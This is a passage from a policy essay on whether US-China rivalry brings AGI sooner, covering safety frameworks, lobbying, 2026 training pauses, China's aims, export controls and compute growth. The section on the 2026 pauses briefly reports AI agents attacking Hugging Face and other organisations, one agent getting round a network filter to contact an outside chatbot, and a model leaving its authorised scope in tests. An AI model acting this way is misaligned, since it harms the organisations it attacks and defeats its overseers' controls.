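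Some studies take longer than companies are willing to wait. Anthropic (2026) supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn whether its models made biological weapons easier to produce. The results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models become available before such trials end. Anthropic evidently didn't wait and applied stricter safeguards as a precaution.

| Precaution | When it happens | What it can delay |
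|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of dangerous capabilities | Before each major release | The release, usually briefly |
| Longer studies by experts | When OpenAI's safety advisers want more evidence | The release |
| Safeguards for a High model | Work starts early but must finish before release | The release, if the work is late |
| Safeguards for a Critical model | During development | Development itself |
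| Long laboratory trials | Alongside development | Usually nothing |

A precaution that holds up the development of the next model delays later models much more than one that only holds up a release. Suppose a company trains a new generation of models every six months and tests each one for a month before release. If it trains the next generation while it tests the last, abolishing the tests would bring the eighth generation forward by one month. If it can't start training until the tests are over, abolishing them would bring the eighth generation forward by eight months. OpenAI's rules for High models are closer to the first case, and its rules for Critical models are closer to the second.

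A company can also use a model internally before releasing it. If the model helps with AI research, as the best ones now do, it can speed up work on its successor during that time. A late release is therefore weak evidence that AGI will be late, although OpenAI requires safeguards for some large-scale internal uses.

### China as an argument against rules

American technology companies were using China to argue against regulation well before most of them talked about AGI. In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, he warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". His notes for the hearing also included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according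 to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025).

The AI Now Institute records that 12 former security officials soon made the same case against antitrust laws, signing a letter in September 2021 that said such laws would make China more competitive. A week later, the signatories' ties to big technology companies came to light. In April 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, a senator and Palantir's chief technology officer argued that a pause would help China.

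In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their use was, so the veto isn't good evidence that the warning about China worked.

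A year later the same argument failed in Congress. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and its supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

The industry then put more money into elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts supporting candidates. It raised over $100 million, and one of its aims is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Transformer reports that Meta has launched two committees, one to influence AI policy in California and one to support candidates for state office. The Meta-funded American Edge Project had already run television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China.

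These companies compete mainly with each other, but that competition is a poor argument against a law that would bind them all equally. To argue that the law would put them at a disadvantage, they have to point to a rival it doesn't cover, and China is the obvious one. A company that is really worried about the cost of complying can therefore cite the rivalry with China instead.

It is less clear that the lobbying has saved much time. SB 1047 required testing but not a state licence, and the companies it mainly targeted had already promised to test their models. President Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked, made developers report on their most powerful models but didn't make them wait for permission to release them. California did pass a narrower law in 2025, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains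 how the company complies with this law and with European rules. According to the document, OpenAI's own framework remains the foundation and goes further than the law in some respects. If so, repealing the law wouldn't save OpenAI much time either.

### Does shedding rules pay?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the idea that a country should win the race first and regulate afterwards. He argues that this makes sense only under three assumptions:

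1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Rules slow development enough to matter.
3. Being first makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers of haste.

Abiri thinks all three are false. He disputes the first with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although America had about ten times as much computing capacity for AI. A lead can therefore shrink quickly, but these scores don't measure it in months. People may like two chatbots almost equally even when one is much better at difficult research. Qian also reports that more recent evaluations still put Chinese models behind. Aschenbrenner would also reply that the lead doesn't have to last if a few months with superintelligence are enough.

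On the second assumption, Abiri argues that good rules can even speed companies up. British financial firms got to market 40% faster through a special testing scheme than through the regulator's normal process. In America, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the system. But these examples compare good regulation with slower regulation, not with no regulation. A drug company that needed no approval wouldn't have to wait for a review. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called clear regulation the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, not AI.

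Only the second assumption matters for when advanced AI arrives. If Abiri is right that sensible rules cause little delay, scrapping them would speed up AI less than both supporters and critics of deregulation tend to think. If he is wrong, scrapping them could bring advanced AI sooner even if America's lead disappeared within months.

Supporters of deregulation reply that rules slow only those who obey them. David Sacks complained that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." But China has had binding rules for generative AI since August 2023. Abiri reports that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. Biden's order did not make anyone wait that long, though Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks.

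Chinese rules are only a partial answer to Sacks's argument, however. They cover services for the public, so a company waiting to launch a chatbot can keep training its next model. Beijing also dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft. Abiri takes this as a sign that China is making its own, narrower version of the sacrifice. An American law against building uncontrollable systems wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so it could reduce only the danger from American ones. But most of the danger probably comes from American developers as long as their models are the most capable in the world.

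Abiri disputes the third assumption, arguing that haste creates dangers at home. He expects more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AGI that nobody can control. Being first doesn't protect a country from any of these, and rivals soon acquire the same capabilities. His argument is persuasive for weapons that small groups could build, but for AGI it depends on how likely developers are to lose control.

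In a related complaint about military AI, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies use the supposed arms race to justify risks that engineers wouldn't accept in other critical systems. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. During the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr developed ways to decide how much risk the public should accept from new technology. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The example shows that a country in an arms race can still set limits on risk. But America was racing to build warheads, not power stations, so strict limits on power stations didn't put it at a disadvantage.

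### What companies have stopped promising

Companies also made their own safety promises, and some have loosened them because of competition. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

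Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The criticism is understandable, because if two companies each need to be only slightly more careful than the least careful developer, that developer sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers only to "another frontier AI developer", so either a Chinese open-weight model or a model from an American rival such as xAI could trigger the clause.

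Around the same time, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The Financial Times had reported that some testers now got days, compared with months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competition, and the rivals it listed, Google, Meta and xAI, were American. OpenAI's framework suggests another reason. The company can now improve models more often and with less training, so it relies on automated tests that can keep up, with occasional longer studies to check them. Automation can make testing faster without making it worse, but a company that releases a model after a few days is less likely to discover what an automated test missed.

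Cutting testing from months to days gets the model to its users much sooner, but it brings AGI sooner only if OpenAI would otherwise have delayed training or using the next model.

Anthropic had made the strongest promise. Its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes this promise. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it admits that this hadn't happened yet.

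Anthropic will now delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk of a catastrophe and it hasn't yet matched them. It has not promised to delay if the race is close and some competitors are careless, which is when a pause might matter most. Later revisions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), up to July 2026, kept an appendix for commitments that depend on competitors.

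Anthropic writes of "competitors" and "other relevant AI developers" without naming a country. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In February 2026 the companies closest to Anthropic were OpenAI and Google, so these phrases more naturally refer to commercial rivals than to China. A month earlier, in a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* that Lockwood quotes on his website, Amodei blamed "the commercial race between AI companies" for making it hard to focus on safety and called legislation the only solution.

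State rivalry may still have contributed indirectly. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed a lack of effective regulation as well as "heightened competition". Anthropic's post says that policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth, while safety has made little progress in Washington. If Congress has failed to act partly because it fears China, that fear also helps explain why American companies can't rely on a law to hold back their American rivals.

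Anthropic also had reasons other than competition for the change. It found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and it thought no company could meet the strictest security standard without government help. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards. Dropping the promise therefore saved no time in February, though it could later if Anthropic reaches a point where the old policy would have made it stop.

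### The pauses of 2026

Five months after Anthropic dropped its promise, the leading American companies began to pause. In July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August, according to Reuters, it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. The pause was close to what OpenAI's framework required, so at least one written promise seems to have been kept despite the competition.

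OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Axios reported on 18 August that the company had paused for two weeks the part of this training that prepares its latest models for release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September.

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. A month earlier, according to Anadolu Agency, it had disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. Of the two measures, only the pause in training slows a model's development by itself.

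On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Neither man promised to slow down by any particular amount. Amodei did not want American companies to slow down by more than their lead over China.

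OpenAI went further later that month, after one of its agents got round a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. It would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Because the pause covered OpenAI's own use of the models, it could slow research more directly than a late release would. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

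Trump refused to put on "brakes" and didn't order any of these pauses. His government's position has changed little since October, and its talks with China haven't limited how fast either country trains its models.

### Slowing down alone

OpenAI slowed down alone for a while, although some people say that no company can, usually because they expect its rivals to overtake it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI still went ahead with its broadest pause, which it announced that same week. So competition doesn't make a pause of a few weeks impossible, even for a company whose closest rival has just released a new model.

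But OpenAI had strong business reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked another company, and more incidents could have brought lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers. It is much harder for a company to pause because of a danger that hasn't appeared yet. Anthropic's old promise was meant for that case, and none of the pauses shows whether a company would stop in it.

The pauses were also too short to test Amodei's argument about China, since he objects only to slowing down by more than America's lead. Trump put that lead at a year or more. If he is right, a two-week pause used up at most 4% of it, and America could slow down by months without China overtaking it, yet Trump refuses to slow down. Someone who thinks the lead is only a few months has a better reason to refuse, but even a lead that short is longer than any pause whose length OpenAI or Anthropic has disclosed.

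The pauses also fit commercial rivalry better than state rivalry because a company that stops for a month risks immediately losing customers to American competitors, whereas China's government gains little from one company's pause if the other American companies carry on. Congress could remove much of the commercial risk by requiring every American developer to meet the same standard. If that standard were a month of testing before release, and companies trained their next models during testing, America's lead in released models would shrink by one month in total, rather than by a month with every new model.

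## China's aims and its response to American pressure

Amodei sees a limit to how far America can slow down because he assumes that Chinese developers would carry on and pull ahead. Many supporters of racing also assume that China's government wants AGI as much as they do. Most specialists in Chinese AI policy think it doesn't, though some of the evidence became harder to interpret during 2026.

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian suggests that anyone wondering whether China takes AGI seriously should ask what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China". She describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai where people joke that the place is "all about bubbles" and that AGI is just a business buzzword. The second question matters more for the race because the Chinese government and Chinese companies have said quite different things about AGI.

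### What the government wants

China's fullest statement of its AI strategy is the AI+ initiative, which the State Council published in August 2025. Transformer points out that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its targets are for adoption, and China could meet them without having the world's best model. According to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, the State Council wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to reach more than 70% of potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

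Chinese officials seem to be pursuing these aims in earnest. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that, in December 2026, the industry ministry said over 30% of large industrial firms were using AI. Officials care about control as well as growth. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a government that wants AI throughout the economy in forms it can monitor and steer.

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to very little. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, had already called for attention to general AI in April 2023. At a Politburo study session in 2025, Xi called AI a "strategic technology" and didn't mention AGI, according to High Capacity, a newsletter by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution.

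In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chan describes Chinese leaders as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They think AI will transform the economy, as computers and the internet did, and they want it in factories, hospitals and government offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

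How the government uses its chips is better evidence of its aims than its documents are. If Chinese leaders thought that AGI was near and would be decisive, they would have a strong reason to pool the country's scarce chips in one or two projects. Transformer found no concerted effort to do this, but the government may be gaining the means. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Paul Triolo expects officials to help allocate the output of new Chinese chip factories. They could favour a single project or spread the chips widely.

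Beijing still cares who leads. Abiri cites a 2018 order from Xi to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in Obama's White House, told Brookings that racing is more "baked into the dynamic" in China than in America, where he thinks politicians mostly use it to justify policies after the fact. But a government can want to lead the world in AI without wanting to reach AGI first. If China's leaders want the best chips, robots and export sales by 2035, they are in a contest with America that no single achievement would end.

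China's armed forces are also interested in AI. The government's 2019 defence white paper described war as becoming "intelligentised", and in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at army-linked institutions had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model to gather and analyse intelligence. Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. Both accounts can be true, because an army can download an open-weight model without its developer's help. Adapting a small American model for intelligence work is also far less ambitious than trying to build AGI.

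### A change of language in 2026

In July 2026, Xi spoke at the World AI Conference for the first time. He promised openness and said AI must always remain under human control. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also said AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, argues in Graylin and colleagues' account that by putting openness first, Beijing implicitly rejects the idea that a few months' lead is decisive.

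Jordan Schneider is more suspicious. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, he compares the speech to Xi's 2017 Davos speech, in which Xi presented China as open for business within weeks of a campaign of economic coercion against South Korea. Schneider thinks Chinese officials see AI as a normal technology to make cheaply and sell abroad, but that they could change their minds quickly if a model frightened them.

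In November *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that has goals in conflict with human expectations and threatens human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing AI development, and some readers think it reflects the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

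Aschenbrenner predicted that China's leaders would start to race once they understood what AGI could do. The *Qiushi* article may be a sign that some of them now take the idea seriously. But a leader who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone has reason to be cautious as well as to hurry, so we can't infer from the article whether Beijing will race.

### What the companies want

Several Chinese companies say they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called it his company's goal in a 2024 interview. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main aim in AI, and Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. By September 2025 Wu was talking about superintelligence. Zhipu, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according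 to jacquesthibs.

AGI may mean less to Chinese laboratories than it does to American executives. At a conference in Shanghai, Alvin Graylin found that the laboratories define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Some prominent Chinese scientists also think that AGI will need a body. If they are right, China's robot makers may affect when AGI arrives more than its chatbot developers do.

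Transformer says these companies invest only a fraction of what their American rivals do, citing the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised and the $13 billion Microsoft put into OpenAI. Comparing a Chinese start-up with one of the richest companies exaggerates the difference. OhmyNews reports that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is raising its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, and that Tencent's rose by 176% in a year. Still, $70 billion is about a tenth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend in 2026. At that rate, the four would spend the equivalent of Alibaba's three-year budget in just under four weeks.

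As in America, customer demand explains much of the spending. The amount of text that ByteDance's Doubao models process each day nearly tripled between the end of 2025 and June 2026. DeepSeek is harder to classify. Graylin says it is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and depends on the expectation that the state will guarantee its future. Part-ownership could let the government influence what DeepSeek works on, though the company still intends to publish its models' weights.

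### How far behind China is

Estimates of how far China is behind the frontier vary because people measure different things. The two best-known figures from 2026 come from the research group Epoch AI and from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Epoch AI has also compared the two countries directly.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight models and the best closed ones | about 4 months |
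| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Two Chinese models and the leading models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | The best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The first figure doesn't measure the gap between countries, because American companies also publish open-weight models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. The second covers only two Chinese models, and only their hacking ability. Another Chinese model might do better, and these two might be further behind at scientific research. The January figure is the closest to what people usually want to know, but it is older and averages over three years.

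The gap also widens and narrows. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk thought America was pulling further ahead in early 2026, until Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in the summer. Even then, Schneider put Kimi K3 below Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. In late 2026 Qian still found Chinese models months behind on general benchmarks. ByteDance's Liang Rubo has admitted that his company's language model trails the best foreign ones, according to OhmyNews.

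Evaluators compare the models they have access to, but American and Chinese companies both have better ones in development. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, so the gap between released models may understate America's lead. Edelman says estimates of that lead range from three to 18 months.

### What export controls take away

In his 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covers a January summit where Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world within three to five years at no more than 20%. He said American companies could devote enormous amounts of compute to research, while he had to use most of his to serve customers.

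Chinese engineers told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the world's best. One described them as "less than H100", referring to a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. Chinese companies therefore still train their best models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad. They also lose engineering time adapting models for Chinese chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after repeated failures to train it on Huawei's chips, which officials had encouraged it to use.

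Several developers argued to Graylin that the compute shortage makes their models less safe because it leads laboratories to cut back on testing. This is plausible, though the developers have an interest in saying it because they want the controls lifted. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk also gathered from Chinese researchers that their companies do only the safety work the law requires because they have little compute to spare.

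By themselves, the export controls would delay AGI only if a Chinese company would otherwise have built it first, or if American developers depend on ideas that Chinese researchers would have found with more compute. Otherwise, the controls may bring AGI slightly closer, because TSMC can make only a limited number of advanced chips, and those that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to American buyers.

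### What they give China a reason to build

The same controls have made China work harder on its own chips. Chan told Brookings that no country has tried to reproduce the entire semiconductor industry by itself, from the chemicals to the design software. He doubts that Huawei's individual chips will ever match Nvidia's. Huawei instead links many weaker chips together, up to 8,192 in its Atlas 950 system. Graylin considers this an expensive but workable way to train models. Linking chips does less to reduce the cost of running the models.

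China's output of advanced AI chips is growing from a low base. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 of them that year. In September, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. That would be a large increase, but an estimate that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's total computing capacity in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's. Graylin mentions congressional projections that China will make a chip as good as Nvidia's H200 in 2028, about four years after Nvidia began shipping the H200.

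It is hard to say how much of this effort is a response to American pressure. China's government set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the sweeping controls of 2022, with about 139 billion yuan. The second fund, in 2019, had about 204 billion, and the third, in 2024, had 344 billion. The biggest increase came after the controls, so they may have pushed China to spend more. But Beijing already wanted its own chips, and the funds were growing before the controls.

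### Doing more with less

Chinese developers have also learned to use compute sparingly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that exchanges data with other chips more slowly, which Nvidia made to comply with the first American export rules. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it valued at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours on H100s to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which V3 beat on most of the tests DeepSeek published.

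The saving came from several techniques. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, only a few of which process each piece of text. It has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones. The company set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, so the others could keep calculating while data moved between chips.

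Only the last of these is clearly a response to export controls, because it makes up for the H800's slow connections. The other two save money on any chip, and American companies were already using mixtures of experts. The controls probably explain part of DeepSeek's efficiency, but companies with all the chips they wanted would also have looked for ways to use fewer.

Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", including efficiency. Their methods can still affect the American frontier. Researchers call physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms "effective compute". If a Chinese company with 10 units of compute publishes a method that doubles what each unit can do, and an American company with 100 units uses it too, the Chinese company will have 20 units of effective compute and the American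 one 200. Export controls that force Chinese engineers to be inventive could therefore speed up American AI, as long as the engineers publish what they find and the Americans hadn't already found it.

### How a follower keeps up

Methods also travel from the United States to China. Chinese researchers read the papers that American researchers publish. A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

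Copying like this can keep a follower close without making the most advanced models arrive sooner. Suppose, with invented figures, an American company needs 12 months to develop each new generation of models, and a Chinese company can match each one five months later by learning from it. If the Chinese company couldn't copy and took 18 months instead, the American models would still arrive on the same dates. A small gap between American and Chinese models is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers are bringing AGI closer.

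China's speed is poor evidence that its companies would overtake American companies that paused. If much of that speed comes from copying American work, Chinese companies would slow down during a pause too. American companies could then pause for five months without losing all of a five-month lead, and Amodei's limit would be less strict than it sounds. Nobody knows how much of China's speed comes from copying, but DeepSeek's work on V3 suggests that Chinese engineers can find important improvements themselves.

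Chinese developers can make their American rivals hurry even by copying them. Americans who see a Chinese model five months behind may fear losing their lead and spend more or test less. Cheap Chinese models also take business from American companies. OhmyNews reports that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, American firms have sent more than 30% of their traffic to Chinese models every week since early February. Many American companies use OpenRouter little or not at all, and American models still earn more there. But losing customers to commercial competition could push American developers to release better models sooner, or leave them with less money to build them.

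Chinese companies may not always share their work so freely. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering restricting exports of China's most advanced models, although laboratory leaders told Graylin they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing weights. Export restrictions would protect Chinese advances and deprive American developers of some useful ideas.

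### A fiction that could come true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, concludes in a 2026 book chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He thinks American companies are racing each other to AGI and using the threat of China to win favourable policies.

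In *The Wire China* in 2025, He and Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought that current methods were promising but probably not sufficient. They added that China's top leaders hadn't made AGI a national target and might not consider it desirable. The Five-Year Plan's wording and the *Qiushi* article came later, so the claim about China's advisers may be out of date.

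Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous because believing it could make it true. American leaders who believe it restrict chip sales and announce that they intend to dominate. Chinese leaders see a rival trying to hold them back and put more money into AI. Americans then point to Chinese progress as proof that they were right. Edelman writes that American restrictions may have helped economic nationalists in Beijing win support for spending so much on chips, though "we may never know".

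Edemilson Paraná describes much the same cycle in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), written for the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. He calls it a "technological security dilemma", in which each country's effort to protect itself alarms the other, even if neither wants to escalate. His argument doesn't depend on where it was published, though the magazine has an obvious reason to publish criticism of American policy.

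Some evidence suggests that Chinese policy reacts to what Americans do and say. In 2018 the United States cut off supplies to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that depended on American chips. Within weeks, Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for", according to Loke.

In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that America wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to its technology. The Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders found this insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip, the H20. This is the clearest case of a statement affecting Chinese policy, although Beijing also had security concerns and wanted to help Chinese chipmakers. If the regulators were responding to Lutnick, the rivalry slowed Chinese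 AI in the short run by leaving Chinese companies with less compute. Beijing probably did not expect AGI within two years, because if it had, it would probably have taken every chip it could get.

Other examples are weaker. Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry over five years, days after Trump launched Stargate in January 2025, but a state bank is unlikely to have prepared such a plan that quickly. At the 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Transformer reported the remark, citing Samm Sacks, who was there. It is a single remark, but if many Chinese officials feel the same, American talk of a race may lead China to take more risks.

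So far the prophecy has come true for chips much more than for AGI. American pressure has probably strengthened Beijing's determination to make its own chips, which may let Chinese companies train much larger models in the 2030s. But China's government hasn't responded with a crash programme to reach AGI first. Chinese companies are only months behind American ones, so they could reach AGI soon after them even if their government never tries to race.

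### Whether Beijing is hiding its aims

People who think China is racing reply that a government seeking a decisive strategic advantage would have every reason not to say so. The Manhattan Project was secret, and China's leaders don't publish their military plans. They could talk about hospitals and factories in public while seeking such an advantage in secret.

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents both sides as a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer points out that China's leaders have backed AI for at least a decade and put large state funds into it. Since that debate appeared in April 2025, the state has acquired its stake in DeepSeek. Reuters reports that Beijing has also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. If officials do restrict exports of the best models, they will be treating those models more like weapons technology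 than like electricity.

These actions also have more ordinary explanations. China's government often buys stakes in promising companies, and Chinese officials had reason to worry about travel after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at America's request in 2018. Chinese companies have also published their best methods and weights for years, which would make little sense in a secret race because American developers can use them too. Free models may weaken American companies by taking their customers, but that would fit a plan to win market share better than a secret effort to build AGI first.

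A secret national AI project would also need chips, and China doesn't have enough good ones for its companies' ordinary work. A project on the scale of the largest American data centres would have to take chips from ByteDance, Alibaba and others, whose customers would notice. Much of the Nvidia hardware that Chinese companies use is in foreign data centres, where Beijing can't easily take it over in secret. A smaller project could stay hidden, but it would be less likely to beat American companies that have far more compute.

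A more likely possibility is that China's leaders aren't racing now but will change their minds. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk describes a scenario in which a Chinese laboratory makes a model far better than any before it, and the state takes partial control, keeps the best version and lets the company release a weaker one. Schneider says that he and two colleagues each gave this a 15% chance. In that scenario, the breakthrough prompts Beijing to race, so the company's work would have brought advanced AI closer before the state stepped in.

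## How much earlier advanced AI arrives because of the rivalry

Nobody has measured how much sooner the rivalry between the American and Chinese governments will bring AGI. But we can work out how much sooner AGI would arrive for a given increase in compute, and then ask whether the rivalry could plausibly have caused an increase that large.

### From extra compute to an earlier date

Developers make progress by using more compute and by finding better algorithms, and effective compute combines the two. If AGI needs G factors of ten more effective compute than today's best models, and effective compute grows by g factors of ten a year, AGI arrives in G/g years.

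Nobody knows what G is. As an illustration, if G is 3, AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year and better algorithms make each unit of compute 3 times as effective each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. That makes g about 1.18 (the base-10 logarithm of 15), so AGI would arrive in 3/1.18 years, or about two and a half.

If compute grew only 4-fold a year without the rivalry, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year and AGI would arrive about three months later. If the rivalry accounted for half of compute growth on a logarithmic scale, compute would grow only 2.2-fold a year without it (2.2 × 2.2 is about 5), and AGI would arrive about 13 months later.

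If compute doubles once and then grows at its old rate, AGI arrives about three months sooner, however far away it is. Faster growth saves more time if AGI is further away, because the extra compute accumulates every year. If G were 6, the saving would be 26 months instead of 13.

Extra compute saves less time when algorithms are improving quickly. If they improved 9-fold a year rather than 3-fold, AGI would arrive in under two years, and losing half of compute growth would delay it by 6 months instead of 13.

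All this assumes that algorithms would improve at the same rate with less compute. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this with an equation that economists use for research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

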